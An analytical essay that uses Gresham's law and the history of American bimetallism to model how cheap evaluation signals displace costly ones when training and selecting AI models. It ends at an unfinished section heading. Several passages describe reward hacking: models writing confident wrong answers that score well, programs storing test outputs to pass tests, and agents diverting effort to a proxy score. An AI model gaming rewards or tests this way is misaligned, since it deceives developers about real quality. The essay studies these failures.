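# Gresham's law as a model of how cheap metrics displace costly ones in AI development

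## Gresham's law and the signals used to train AI models

Gresham's law is a principle of monetary economics, usually quoted as "bad money drives out good". Economists who have studied it closely prefer a narrower version, in which cheap money drives out dear money when sellers and creditors must take both at the same price. In the textbook case, a worn silver shilling and a new one both count as a shilling, so people spend the worn coin and keep the new one, and the coins in circulation get worse over time.

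Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have to judge their models by measurements that vary in cost. A programming test costs a fraction of a cent to run, while paying a physician to read a model's medical answers costs much more. Both results may end up as points in the same total, and the question is whether the cheap measurement then displaces the expensive one for the same reason that worn shillings displace new ones. No published work appears to develop this comparison. AI researchers who worry about faulty measurements instead tend to cite Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This section therefore introduces the two sides of the comparison separately, starting with money.

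### Coins, mints and legal tender

A coin of precious metal has a face value, which is the sum at which it pays a debt or buys goods, and a metal value, which is what a goldsmith or foreign merchant will give for its silver or gold. The two can start out equal and then diverge because coins wear down, people clip slivers from the edges, and governments short of money strike new coins with the old name and less silver. Such a coin passes at par when a shopkeeper accepts it at face value, whatever it weighs.

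Shopkeepers may do this because weighing coins is slow or because the law requires it. Legal tender is money that a creditor cannot lawfully refuse in payment of a debt. According to the economist George Selgin's encyclopedia entry *Gresham's Law* (2003), anyone in Tudor England who paid or took coin above its proclaimed value risked a fine, prison and the loss of the money.

Before the late nineteenth century, many countries used both gold and silver as money, a system called bimetallism. Their laws had to fix how much silver counted as equal to a given amount of gold, a rate called the mint ratio. The law that founded the American mint (U.S. Mint, *Coinage Act of April 2, 1792*) made fifteen pounds of pure silver equal in all payments to one pound of pure gold, a mint ratio of 15:1. It also made the coins of both metals legal tender and gave everyone the right to exchange bullion (uncoined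 metal) for coins at the mint. This right is called free coinage, where "free" means open to everyone. The American mint also charged no fee, except that it kept half of one percent of the metal when a customer wanted coins immediately.

The market ratio is the rate at which gold and silver trade as bullion. Mines, jewellers and foreign mints affect it, and the legislature of a small country has almost no influence over it. A mint ratio set by law can therefore match the market ratio when the law passes and differ from it a few years later.

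### The law, correctly stated

The British economist Henry Dunning Macleod named the law in 1858 after Sir Thomas Gresham, a merchant who served as the English crown's financial agent in Antwerp. Gresham had written to Elizabeth I in 1558 that good and bad coin cannot circulate together, to explain why gold had left the country after Henry VIII and Edward VI took much of the silver out of the coinage. Aristophanes had already joked about the effect in *The Frogs* in 405 BC, and the Norman bishop Nicolas Oresme had set out the principle in the fourteenth century.

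In *Uses and Abuses of Gresham's Law in the History of Money*, Mundell (1998) calls the claim that good and bad money cannot circulate together a glaring error. He also criticizes the popular slogan "bad money drives out good" and instead writes "cheap money drives out dear, if they exchange for the same price".

The second clause matters most. Mundell says the law operates only when two kinds of money are worth the same for some purposes and different amounts for others. His typical case is a new drachma and a worn one. Each buys the same loaf in the market at home, but the new one is worth more in the melting pot or in a foreign port where merchants weigh coins. Someone who owns both loses nothing by spending the worn coin and can still melt or export the new one. If the coins were worth the same everywhere, nobody would care which to spend. The owner would also have no reason to hold back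 the new drachma if shopkeepers charged by the weight of silver in each coin, because it would then buy more bread.

Without that condition, "bad money drives out good" is false. Mundell thinks the opposite slogan is closer to the historical record. The Persian daric, the florins and ducats of the Italian cities, the pound sterling and the dollar all became international money because they were reliable, and they displaced weaker currencies. Fisher (1911), in *The Purchasing Power of Money*, attributes the difference to who chooses the coin. At home the payer usually chooses, and he picks the coin that costs him least to part with. In foreign trade the recipient chooses, since no legal tender law binds him, and he accepts only the best. Fisher also objects to the word "bad", because a bent or defaced coin drives out others only if it is cheaper to pay with. Economists still disagree about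 how often the law has held in practice, and about whether it needs legal compulsion, as Selgin believes, or whether convenience can be enough.

### A debt of one ounce of gold

Suppose the mint ratio of silver to gold is 15:1 and the market ratio is 15.5:1. By law, a debtor can settle the same debt with coins containing either one ounce of gold or fifteen ounces of silver. If he owns an ounce of gold, he could have it coined and pay with that. Or he could sell it on the bullion market for 15.5 ounces of silver, have fifteen of them coined to pay the debt, and keep the other half ounce, about 3.2% of what the gold fetched. The creditor cannot refuse the silver coins, and every other debtor can make the same calculation, so silver goes to the mint and gold goes elsewhere.

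The trade has costs, however. Someone must carry the gold to a buyer and the silver back, and the mint may charge for its work. Write *m* for the market ratio, *k* for the mint ratio and *c* for all these costs as a share of the silver. The debtor comes out ahead only if

*m*(1 − *c*) > *k*,

which at 15.5 and 15 means costs below about 3.2%. The American fee of half a percent for immediate coins would trim his gain from 0.5 to about 0.42 ounces. Costs of 4% would wipe it out, and he would pay in gold after all. There is thus a band around the mint ratio within which both metals can stay in use, as Nogues-Marco (2013), in *Competing Bimetallic Ratios*, points out.

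Her two cities suggest how narrow the band was. In the middle of the eighteenth century the legal ratio was 15.21 in London and 14.65 in Amsterdam, a difference of 3.8%, and the market ratio stayed close to the Dutch figure. That difference was enough for Amsterdam to keep both metals while London ended up on a gold standard in all but name. Gold drove out silver in London, the reverse of the debtor's case, because the English mint ratio valued gold above its market price. People pay with whichever metal counts for more at the mint than on the market, so either metal can be the bad money.

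### When both monies stay

Even when the gain exceeds the costs, the dear money need not vanish. As long as there is too little cheap money to meet the whole demand for money, Mundell argues, some of the dear money has to stay and do the rest of the work. He takes his arithmetic from David Hume, who in 1752 imagined a kingdom that could hold 30 million in money. If 12 million of it is paper, the other 18 million is gold and silver. In symbols,

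*M* = *R* + *D*,

where *M* is the total demand for money, *D* the cheap money and *R* the dear. Raise *D* to 20 million and *R* falls to 10 million. At 30 million the metal is gone, and only further issues beyond that point push up prices. Mundell expects the real limit to come sooner, because people who see the metal leaving begin to hoard it. If public confidence requires a third of the money to be metal, paper can replace two-thirds and no more.

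The process also starts only when there are more coins than people need. While supply matches demand, worn and new coins can circulate together for generations. When the government issues extra coins, or people need fewer, some must go out of circulation, and the best go first. According to Fisher, savers hoard them, smiths melt them down, and merchants send them abroad to sellers who will accept nothing worse.

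Fisher describes a second limit on displacement, which works through prices. As the mint absorbs silver, silver bullion becomes scarcer and more expensive, while gold leaving circulation makes gold bullion cheaper. This moves the market ratio towards the mint ratio. If the two ratios become equal while some gold coins are still in use, the displacement stops, at least until mine output moves the market ratio again.

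A premium would also keep undervalued money in circulation. If shopkeepers gave more for a gold coin than its legal value, its owner would be willing to spend it. Fisher thought such bargains were too awkward to use on a large scale. Selgin concedes that undervalued silver coins may circulate at a premium, since people need small change and gold coins are too valuable to provide it.

Mundell extends the law beyond money. He writes that cheap gifts drive out expensive ones, and bad theory drives out good, provided that the two count as equal from some standpoint. Selgin rejects this broad reading. The law can apply to AI only if developers use cheap and expensive measurements in a way that treats them as equal in some respect.

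### How a language model learns from rewards

A language model is a program that continues a text. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first tune these by training the program to predict each next word in an enormous body of writing. The resulting model is fluent but not especially useful. Much of what users notice about a finished model comes from a later stage called reinforcement learning.

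In each round, the model receives a prompt, such as a request for a program that sorts a list, and produces several answers. Some procedure gives each answer a number, called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward answers more probable and low-reward answers less probable. Developers repeat this over many prompts. A quality that developers want in an answer affects this stage of training only to the extent that it affects the reward.

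For a sorting program, the number can come from a set of automatic tests. For a letter of condolence no such test exists, and developers turn to people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The usual assumption is that if it gives answers A and B the scores *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub>, a rater will prefer A with probability

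1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>).

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. From then on the reward model stands in for the raters and can score as many answers as the training requires. Because it only imitates them, developers commonly subtract a penalty when the language model strays from its starting point. Training then pushes up

average reward − *β* × (distance from the original model),

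where a larger *β* keeps the model closer to home. The penalty does not always suffice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a familiar failure, in which a model learns to write long, confident answers that earn high scores from the reward model and are factually wrong.

A developer can also use another language model to grade the answers against a written rubric. The developer can add several of these rewards together, first multiplying each by a weight that sets how much one unit of that reward counts.

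### Choosing which model to release

Training leaves a developer with many candidate models, saved at different moments or trained with different settings. To choose among them, the developer runs benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. It may also ask specialists to look for faults, or give a candidate to a small share of users and compare their clicks and return visits with everyone else's. Here, "signal" means any measurement of this sort, whether the developer uses it to train a model, choose between models or present one to the public.

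Using a signal to select models can also make it less reliable, though less so than training on it does. If a developer tries fifty candidates on one benchmark and keeps the best, part of the winner's lead will be luck, or a good fit to the quirks of that benchmark. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* calls this adaptive overfitting, in which information about the test leaks into the developer's decisions even when no test question enters the training data. It recommends keeping a private test set and refreshing benchmarks often. A held-out test is one the developer doesn't use for training or tuning, so that its score remains informative.

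*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) puts the difficulty in an equation. The public cannot see the quality *q* of a model, only its score *s*, and

*s* = *q* + *u*,

where *u* is measurement error. The paper's point concerns *u*. Its size depends on how valid the benchmark still is, and a fixed benchmark loses validity as models improve. Once nearly every model can answer nearly every question, a difference of a point or two between them reveals little about *q*. Someone then has to write harder questions.

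### What a signal costs

The cost of measuring is what the developer pays to obtain a signal. An automatic test takes an engineer some hours to write and can then run a million times for the price of the computing. Clicks are a by-product of ordinary use. A model grader costs one more run of a language model for each answer. Expert review costs more, because a lawyer who checks contracts has to read each one, and the tenth takes about as long as the first. A field trial costs more still. To find out whether a tutoring model helps pupils, a developer must recruit schools and wait for the exam results. More money does not always solve the problem. *The Benchmark Ceiling* argues that the questions hard enough to keep a benchmark valid depend on the judgement of elite specialists, who are scarce.

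Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every answer, often for millions of them, so the lawyer can't grade each one herself. Her judgement is used indirectly, through a reward model or a rubric, or later, in a review of the finished candidate. A developer who runs automatic tests because lawyers are expensive is only being thrifty, and Mundell distinguishes thrift from Gresham's law. Thrift is the preference everyone has for the cheaper of two means to the same end. Gresham's law describes how the mix of monies in use changes when both must be accepted at the same value.

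The cost of satisfying a signal, as distinct from the cost of checking it, is the effort or training a model needs to score one more unit. Coins have both costs, since the payer gives up metal and a shopkeeper who wants to know how much must weigh the coin. In AI the two costs can differ greatly. The tests for a sorting program take almost no effort to run. A genuine solution has to sort any list, but a program that only stores the right outputs for the lists in the tests also gets full marks.

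*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) examines agents that improve themselves by proposing patches, with a language model as judge. It concludes that under enough pressure, a system will tend to satisfy the reward instead of the true aim if the reward is learnable and easier to satisfy. Model graders fit that description because their errors are systematic. In six rounds of adjusting the judge on a benchmark of 54 directories, changing the rubric's content in rounds two to five brought no progress. The only gain came from constraining the order of the output.

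The paper still uses model graders because, it argues, nothing else can judge meaning at scale, but it does not let them make the final decision. A patch that fails a mechanical check is rejected, whatever its grade. Under that rule the two signals no longer have a fixed exchange rate, since no amount of approval makes up for a failed test. The paper is probably too confident in claiming that passing the mechanical checks takes no less effort than doing what they are meant to enforce, since the sorting program with the stored outputs would pass them.

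## Gold and silver in the United States, and the dispute over the law

Between 1792 and 1853 the United States ran something close to an experiment on Gresham's law. Congress fixed a mint ratio between gold and silver, world prices moved away from it, Congress changed the ratio, and prices moved again. In each period people took the overvalued metal to the mint. Most of the figures come from the economist J. Laurence Laughlin's 1880s history of American bimetallism.

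| Period | Mint ratio | Market ratio | Overvalued metal, brought to the mint | Metal leaving circulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1792 | 15 | about 15 | neither | neither |
| 1805–1833 | 15 | 15.04 to 16.25 | silver | gold |
| 1834 | 16 | about 15.7 | gold | silver, slowly |
| 1853 | 15.99 | about 15.4 | gold | silver, including small change |

### Silver comes in and gold goes out

Alexander Hamilton, the first Treasury secretary, chose a 15:1 ratio of silver to gold, almost exactly the market ratio in Hamburg from 1790 to 1793. A silver dollar contained 371.25 grains of pure silver, and the ten-dollar gold coin, the eagle, contained 247.5 grains of pure gold. Then silver became cheaper. By the late 1790s an ounce of gold bought about 15.5 ounces of silver in Hamburg, which was also the French mint ratio, and in the 1820s it bought nearly 15.8. A rival series that Laughlin prints beside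 the Hamburg figures falls from 16.15 in 1815 to 13.52 in 1816, so a single year's ratio is weak evidence.

Laughlin explains how dealers in money profited. A broker took fifteen ounces of silver to the mint to be coined, then exchanged the coins at face value for gold coins containing one ounce of gold. He melted the gold and sold it for as much as sixteen ounces of silver, kept one ounce, and took the other fifteen back to the mint. He could repeat this as long as people parted with gold coins at face value. Laughlin says most people did, because few followed bullion prices or cared to do the arithmetic.

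The mint's records fit this account. Silver coinage rose after 1805, and gold coinage almost ceased soon after the War of 1812. *Change of the Legal Ratio by the Act of 1834*, a later chapter of the book reproduced on Econlib, describes a contract by the Bank of the United States to import gold and silver from London, in equal amounts if practicable, at the American ratio of 15:1. By 1819 the bank had received more than $2 million in silver and no gold.

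Historians have disagreed about when the gold left. Some blamed Britain, which began buying gold heavily after Parliament decided in 1819 to make banknotes convertible again. Laughlin thought that gold had begun to disappear by 1810 and had virtually gone before 1820, and he could point to a resolution in Congress on the subject in November 1818. But one of his footnotes fits a date after 1819 better. In November 1819 a branch of the Bank of the United States still held $165,000 in gold coin and only $118,000 in silver. By February 1821 it had $700,000 in silver and $1,200 in gold. Gold may have disappeared from everyday trade years before the banks ran out of it.

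### The change to 16:1

In June 1834 Congress cut the gold in an eagle to 232 grains and left the silver dollar unchanged, which put the mint ratio at 16:1 from the end of July. *Coinage Laws of the United States, 1792 to 1903* (Government Printing Office, 1904) lists the new coins' weights. The market ratio was about 15.7:1, so the law now overvalued gold. In Laughlin's example, $15,700 in silver bought enough gold bullion to make $16,000 in gold coins. Anyone with a debt of $16,000 could save $300, or 1.9%, by paying it in gold.

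Congress knew what would happen. The House committee's original bill had a ratio of 15.625, close to the market, and members voted 127 to 52 against going back to it. Gorham of Massachusetts warned that the country would soon have no silver in circulation. Cambreleng of New York said openly that the purpose was to secure a permanent circulation of gold coins. Owners of new gold mines in the South wanted a better price for their metal, and opponents of the Bank of the United States wanted gold to replace its notes. The majority in 1834 seems to have intended the result, which is hard to reconcile with Selgin's description of Gresham's law as an unintended consequence of legislation.

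Gold began to arrive that autumn, in quantities that caused some alarm in London about the Bank of England's reserves. But it displaced silver slowly, because the 1.9% difference left little profit after freight and brokers' fees. A small correction in 1837 raised the gold in an eagle to 232.2 grains and put the ratio at 15.99. The mint did not receive gold on a large scale until 1843, when Russian mines were adding to the supply.

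### Small change in 1853

Gold discoveries in California and Australia then sped up the shift from silver to gold. World gold output rose from about $38 million a year in the 1840s to more than $150 million after 1850, according to Laughlin's *The Gold Discoveries and the Act of 1853*, on Econlib. By 1853 an ounce of gold bought only about 15.4 ounces of silver. A debtor who owed 1,600 ounces of silver could now save 60 of them by paying in gold, compared with 30 at the 1834 market ratio.

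A silver dollar was now worth about 104 cents in gold, so nobody wanted to spend one. The same was true of two half-dollars or ten dimes, because Congress had put as much silver in them as in a silver dollar. Brokers collected the coins to sell as bullion, and shops ran short of change.

Congress responded in 1853 by reducing the silver in a dollar's worth of small coins from 371.25 grains to 345.6, a cut of 6.91%. Scientific American's *The New Silver Coin* listed the new weights, with the half-dollar at 192 grains and the silver dollar unchanged. A gold dollar would buy about 357 grains of silver bullion, so anyone who melted a dollar's worth of the new coins would lose money.

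The law now overvalued small silver coins, and under free coinage people would have rushed silver to the mint. Congress therefore ended the public's right to have silver made into small coins, let the Treasury decide how many to issue, and made them legal tender only up to five dollars. Andrew Johnson, the future president, objected that Congress could not make 93 cents' worth of silver equal to a dollar unless it had found the philosopher's stone. The coins nevertheless passed at face value beside gold for years, because people needed them and the supply was limited. But the mint later began buying all the silver that private sellers offered, and a Treasury report of 1870 blamed that practice for a discount on silver coin.

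### Who would trade at a loss?

Laughlin's broker needs somebody to keep giving him an ounce of gold for fifteen ounces of silver when the market would pay nearly sixteen. Rolnick and Weber (1983), in *Gresham's Law or Gresham's Fallacy*, found no convincing explanation of the law and many exceptions to it. In the 1986 journal version, which Selgin quotes, they argue that a mint trading at such a rate would not last long, and that a public willing to trade at it would have to be very naive.

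Rolnick and Weber expected undervalued coins to circulate at a premium instead, unless the premium was too much trouble to use. On a payment of a thousand silver dollars, a 4% premium is $40, which is worth calculating. On a dime it is four-tenths of a cent, less than the smallest American coin, the half-cent. They therefore proposed their own law, under which undervalued small coins tend to disappear and undervalued large ones usually stay in use at a premium.

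In the early nineteenth century, Spanish dollars traded at a premium of a quarter to a half percent over American ones because they contained slightly more silver. In 1835 a New York hotel-keeper who needed silver had to pay a broker half a percent to change gold into half-dollars. Mundell therefore overstates the case when he writes that no premium can or will be paid on the better coins while both kinds circulate.

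The order in which American silver coins disappeared is harder to reconcile with Rolnick and Weber's account. In 1852 the chairman of the Senate finance committee reported that exporters had taken the silver dollar and half-dollar out of circulation, but not yet the dime and half-dime. He thought the demand for small change made the smallest coins worth more than their legal value. Within a year the House heard that the country had almost no small change left, so the dimes may simply have disappeared later. Even so, by the chairman's account the large coins went first, whereas Rolnick and Weber's account implies that they should have stayed in circulation at a premium.

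### Selgin's prisoner's dilemma

Selgin argues that Gresham's law does not require the broker to have a partner, because nobody has to exchange good money for bad at the official rate. A debtor pays in bad coin, and the creditor faces a penalty if he refuses it or accepts it only below its official value. The American mint never offered to exchange one metal for the other. Under the act of 1792, people who brought it gold or silver received coins of the same metal.

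Selgin (1996), in *Salvaging Gresham's Law*, describes the result as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than they could have been. He explains it in words, but numbers make it easier to follow. Suppose a good coin contains 10 grams of silver and a bad one 6, and both are legally worth one shilling. A baker decides whether to sell a full loaf or a small one for a shilling. The full loaf costs him the equivalent of 6 grams of silver to bake and is worth 14 to the customer. The small one costs him 4 and is worth 8. The customer has one coin of each kind and chooses which to spend. Each cell of the table gives the customer's gain and then the baker's, in grams of silver.

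| | Full loaf | Small loaf |
|---|---|---|
| Customer pays the good coin | 4, 4 | −2, 6 |
| Customer pays the bad coin | 8, 0 | 2, 2 |

The customer is 4 grams better off paying with the bad coin, whichever loaf the baker sells, and the baker is 2 grams better off selling the small loaf, whichever coin the customer uses. So they end up with 2 grams each, although they would have had 4 each if they had traded a good coin for a full loaf. The customer keeps the good coin at home, and a shilling buys less bread.

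Without the law, the baker can offer a full loaf for a good shilling and a small one for a bad shilling. The customer gains 4 grams by paying with the good coin and only 2 with the bad, so he spends the good one. Good money now drives out bad, even though the coins and the bread are the same.

The baker can do this only if he can tell the coins apart. Otherwise he has to treat them alike, even where no law requires it. Velde, Weber and Wright (1997), in *A Model of Commodity Money*, modelled this difficulty with traders who meet in pairs and bargain over light and heavy coins that they do not always recognise. In the model, both kinds of coin can circulate, or only one, or neither. When both do, they may pass by weight or at face value. Gresham's law therefore holds in some of these outcomes and fails in others. Bignon and Dutu (2006), in *Moneychangers and Commodity Money*, add experts who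 can certify a coin, and ask when a buyer would choose to consult one.

Selgin doubts that such difficulties are enough to explain the historical record. People save trouble by rejecting unfamiliar or awkward coins, but whether those are the good coins or the bad ones depends on which kind people already use to quote prices. If convenience were the only cause, good money should have displaced bad about as often as the reverse, but bad money has displaced good far more often.

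### What the cases show

England's debased coinage gives Selgin his best evidence. He points out that Rolnick and Weber, who drew their examples from bimetallism and paper money, left out debasement, which the early statements of the law were about. The Tudor penalties forced people to take good and bad silver coins at the same value, and the good ones disappeared. Elizabeth later took Gresham's advice and lowered the legal value of the bad shillings, a step that Selgin says can bring good coins back into open circulation. Selgin follows the economist Frank Fetter in arguing that debasement sends good coins abroad only indirectly, by adding to the number of coins and so raising prices, including the price of bullion, until exporting the good coins is profitable.

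During the American Civil War, the same paper money had opposite effects in different parts of the country. In February 1862 Congress authorised $150 million in notes, soon known as greenbacks, and made them legal tender. By 1 July, gold coins cost about 18% more in greenbacks than their face value and had stopped circulating. They did not return to circulation until 1879.

Small silver coins also disappeared from circulation, despite the precautions of 1853. Laughlin's *The Gold Standard, 1853-1873*, on Econlib, calculates that a dollar's worth of these coins contained silver worth 96.96 cents in gold. Melting them became profitable as soon as a paper dollar fell below that value, which it had done by the beginning of June. Newspapers were reporting a shortage of coins on 2 July. Merchants issued tickets and tokens as change, and Congress authorised small notes modelled on postage stamps.

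Gold had a market price in greenbacks throughout these years, so in one sense it traded at a premium. But people bought and sold it as a commodity, whereas Rolnick and Weber claimed it would stay in circulation. Greenfield and Rockoff (1995), in *Gresham's Law in Nineteenth-Century America*, tested both views on this episode and on the earlier rivalry between American and foreign silver dollars. They found that Gresham's law worked well and that the premium view did not.

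In California, however, gold remained the ordinary money and greenbacks passed at a discount. Rolnick and Weber cite this as evidence against Gresham's law. Selgin replies that the state's authorities refused to enforce the federal legal tender act, so the condition for Gresham's law was missing. *Circulating Medium During Civil War* describes how businessmen there looked for ways to stop debtors forcing greenbacks on them. A state law of April 1863 let them write contracts that only gold could settle. Californians also had little experience of paper money, which may have made them readier to resist it. Even so, the contrast with the rest of the country is what Selgin's argument predicts. It is difficult to explain by the inconvenience of premiums, because a merchant in New York could have calculated them as well as one in San Francisco.

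In California, good money had already driven out bad. After the gold rush, private firms there minted their own coins, and Reason's *California Gold 1849–65* (1976) reports that private coins and ingots were the state's main money until at least 1855. The coins were denominated in dollars, but nobody had to accept them. Selgin writes that the makers of the better coins prospered and the less reputable mints failed. A shopkeeper could in principle have accepted a poor coin for the gold it contained, but weighing it to work out its value was a nuisance, so he refused it.

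Two other cases suggest that Selgin overstates the importance of legal penalties. An American law of 1793 made a Spanish dollar legal tender for a full dollar only if it weighed at least 415 grains. By the 1830s many Spanish coins were badly worn, yet people customarily took them without regard to weight, though no law required it, and Laughlin says that they helped to drive out American silver. Mundell describes the reverse at Syracuse in the fourth century BC, where the tyrant Dionysius put a false value on his coins and threatened death to anyone who refused them at that value, but they soon fell to the value of their metal.

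Selgin's account fits these cases with one change. Good money disappears when the person being paid has to treat both kinds alike. A law can cause this, but so can habit or an inability to tell the coins apart. A law that people can evade does not force them to treat the coins alike.

### Ordinary substitution

Selgin and Mundell disagree about how far the law extends. Mundell counts the replacement of gold by paper as an example of it, and cites Adam Smith, who welcomed paper money as much cheaper than gold and silver and sometimes just as convenient. Selgin objects that banks would exchange many of those notes for coin on demand, and that the notes were not legal tender. A shopkeeper could refuse such a note, and he accepted it because he thought it as good as the coin he could exchange it for. On Selgin's view this is ordinary substitution, in which a cheaper tool replaces a more expensive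 one that does the same job.

Selgin's objection does not apply to all of Mundell's account. In another of Mundell's examples, which follows Hume's arithmetic, a British government issues £1 million in legal-tender notes and a million gold sovereigns go abroad. Creditors at home cannot refuse the notes, so Selgin could accept this example as Gresham's law, though not the one in which people accept a banknote freely.

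One way to distinguish a redeemable note from a debased shilling is to ask whether the person being paid would accept it at face value if he knew exactly what he was getting and could refuse it. He would accept the note but not the shilling. The payer saves something in both cases, but he saves it at the recipient's expense only when he pays with the shilling.

The same question applies to a developer who replaces a panel of physicians with an automatic test. If the test ranks medical models exactly as the physicians would, the developer is only saving money. But if the test misses dangerous advice that the physicians would have caught, and its scores still count as much as theirs, it is closer to the debased shilling.

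## From coins to evaluation signals: a model with fixed weights

A team that has paid physicians to review its medical model can displace their judgement in two ways. It can stop commissioning reviews, so the signal falls out of use, or it can keep paying for them but train the model on a total in which the physicians' marks hardly count, so the signal loses its influence. Different costs drive the two outcomes.

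### Two payers

In the case of coins, the debtor chooses what to hand over. AI development has two counterparts to the debtor.

The team developing a model has to show progress by some date, chooses what to measure, and pays for the measurement. *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a comparison of ways to evaluate machine translation, estimates that having a professional expert evaluate 10,000 translated segments once costs about $48,920. Using an evaluator built from several language models costs about $1,720, so a team could check 28 versions of its model with it for the price of one expert evaluation. Expert judgement also takes time. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of models on tasks from real occupations, experts took over an hour on average to grade each comparison.

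A cheap grader can be nearly as good as the costly experts it replaces. *GDPval*'s automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 71%. But an agreement rate does not show whether the grader's errors are random or consistently favour, say, a polished layout. If they favour layout, a team that picks candidates by the grader's score will tend to pick the one with the best layout.

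The other payer, figuratively speaking, is the model under training. Training moves its behaviour towards whatever brings reward most readily. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) uses a similar simplification for finished models, treating a language model as an agent that maximises a given reward within a computing budget. The model under training does not bear the cost of measurement, and its training is shaped by how hard each signal is to satisfy.

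A signal that is easy to measure can still be hard to satisfy. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct final answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). A computer can check either instantly. Yet one model reached a full score for length within about 100 training steps, while its correctness fell at first and recovered only later.

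A reward that is simple to check is not always easy to earn. *SAW* (He, Bi et al., 2026) trained a model to use software tools, rewarding it for correct calls and for the right format. The format is simpler to check, but the model learned the format later. Correctness levelled off around step 25 to 30, and the format reward stayed near zero until correctness had almost stopped rising.

The scales of the two rewards may partly explain this. The format reward ran from 0 to 1 and the correctness reward from −3 to 3, so at equal weights the model could gain up to six points from correctness but only one from format. Reward weights are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of each reward.

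### The condition for displacement

Take a cheap signal A and a costly signal B. Let *w* be the reward for one point on a signal, *c* the effort it takes to gain that point, and *v* what the point is really worth to the developer. One unit of effort spent on A brings a reward of *w*<sub>A</sub>/*c*<sub>A</sub>, and the same effort spent on B brings *w*<sub>B</sub>/*c*<sub>B</sub>. Training favours A when the first quantity is larger, which means

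*w*<sub>B</sub>/*w*<sub>A</sub> < *c*<sub>B</sub>/*c*<sub>A</sub>.

This is harmful if the effort would have produced more real value on B, that is, if *v*<sub>B</sub>/*c*<sub>B</sub> is greater than *v*<sub>A</sub>/*c*<sub>A</sub>. Putting the two together gives the condition for harmful displacement:

*w*<sub>B</sub>/*w*<sub>A</sub> < *c*<sub>B</sub>/*c*<sub>A</sub> < *v*<sub>B</sub>/*v*<sub>A</sub>.

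Suppose a point on A takes 1 unit of effort and is worth 1 to the developer, while a point on B takes 4 units and is worth 10. The reward counts the points equally. With 100 units of effort, training can gain 100 points on A or 25 on B. Training to maximize the reward therefore produces the 100 points on A, which are worth 100 to the developer, even though the 25 points on B would have been worth 250.

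The left-hand inequality is Gresham's law. Let A be an ounce of silver and B an ounce of gold. The mint ratio of 15 corresponds to *w*<sub>B</sub>/*w*<sub>A</sub> and the market ratio of 15.5 to *c*<sub>B</sub>/*c*<sub>A</sub>, so the debtor pays in silver. The right-hand inequality has no counterpart in that trade, because the bullion price is both what the debtor gives up and what the creditor could get. The creditor therefore loses whatever the debtor saves. When training neglects B, by contrast, the developer loses 150 and nobody gains it.

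If a point on B were worth only 3, spending all the effort on B would yield 75, and the developer would be right to let A displace it. The reward would still overvalue A, since it treats the two as equal when B is worth three times as much, but B's higher value would not make up for the extra effort it takes. Choosing A would then be thrift, which Mundell distinguished from Gresham's law.

A premium on B can bring effort back to it. In the original example, any reward above 4 per point on B moves all the effort there, even though a point on B is truly worth 10. The weights can therefore be inexact as long as they fall on the right side of the cost ratio.

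The same inequality applies to the team, with the cost of measuring in place of *c*. At the translation prices above, an expert pass costs about 28 times as much as an automated one. If each fills one line of a progress report, the team will buy automated passes. That does harm only if one expert pass is worth more than 28 automated ones, which is probably not the case for engineers who adjust a model every day but may well be for a hospital about to give patients translated instructions.

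*Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of the all-or-nothing result. It studies people who change something about themselves to pass an automated assessment, such as a credit check. If costs rise in proportion to effort, a person can do no better than put all their effort into the one feature that contributes most per unit of cost. A doctor may prefer that patients lower their risk of heart disease by eating better, but if a drug improves the risk score more per unit of cost, patients will put all their effort into taking the drug.

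That result assumes that people know exactly how the decision works. Efthymiou and colleagues show that spreading effort over several features can be better when people are unsure. A team that does not know which results a release committee will care about has a similar reason to keep using several kinds of measurement.

### Diminishing returns

In practice the first points on a signal are usually the easiest. Suppose that *a* units of effort on A bring √*a* points and *b* units on B bring ½√*b*. The same number of points still takes four times as much effort on B as on A, but each further point costs more than the last. With equal weights, training maximises

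√*a* + ½√*b*, where *a* + *b* = 100.

Reward is highest when one more unit of effort adds the same reward on either signal, so 1/(2√*a*) = 1/(4√*b*). This gives *a* = 4*b*, or 80 units on A and 20 on B. A point on B is worth 10 to the developer, who would therefore rather maximise *√a* + 5√*b*. That requires *b* = 25*a*, or about 4 units on A and 96 on B. Training still puts some effort into B, but far less than the developer wants, and the developer gets a value of 31 instead of a possible 51.

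The table shows what happens as the developer raises the weight on B and leaves the weight on A at 1.

| Weight on B | Constant returns: effort on B | Constant returns: value | Diminishing returns: effort on B | Diminishing returns: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 20 | 31.3 |
| 2 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 42.4 |
| 4 | any split | 100 to 250 | 80 | 49.2 |
| 10 | 100 | 250 | 96 | 51.0 |
| 20 | 100 | 250 | 99 | 50.7 |

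With constant returns, raising the weight has no effect until it reaches 4, where the full effect occurs at once. Diminishing returns remove this threshold. Any weight below 10 then leaves B undersupplied, but a weight of 4 recovers nearly all the lost value, so a developer with only a rough idea of what B is worth could still do much better than equal weights.

The model has a parallel to Fisher's limit on displacement, where the market ratio moves towards the mint ratio. As more effort goes into A, each further point on A takes more effort to gain. At the 80:20 split, one more point takes about 18 units of effort on either signal, so the ratio of effort per point has fallen from 4:1 to 1:1, which equals the ratio of the weights.

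The 80:20 split follows the pattern that Efthymiou and colleagues found for costs that rise faster than effort, where people put some effort into every feature that helps them pass. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) reports a comparable result for a firm that employs an AI agent. The agent divides its capacity between earning profit for the firm and raising a proxy score, which has diminishing returns. It diverts capacity to the score until the expected income lost equals the gain in the score. The firm's owner can decide how much work to delegate but cannot enforce how the agent uses its capacity.

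### Bonuses for teachers

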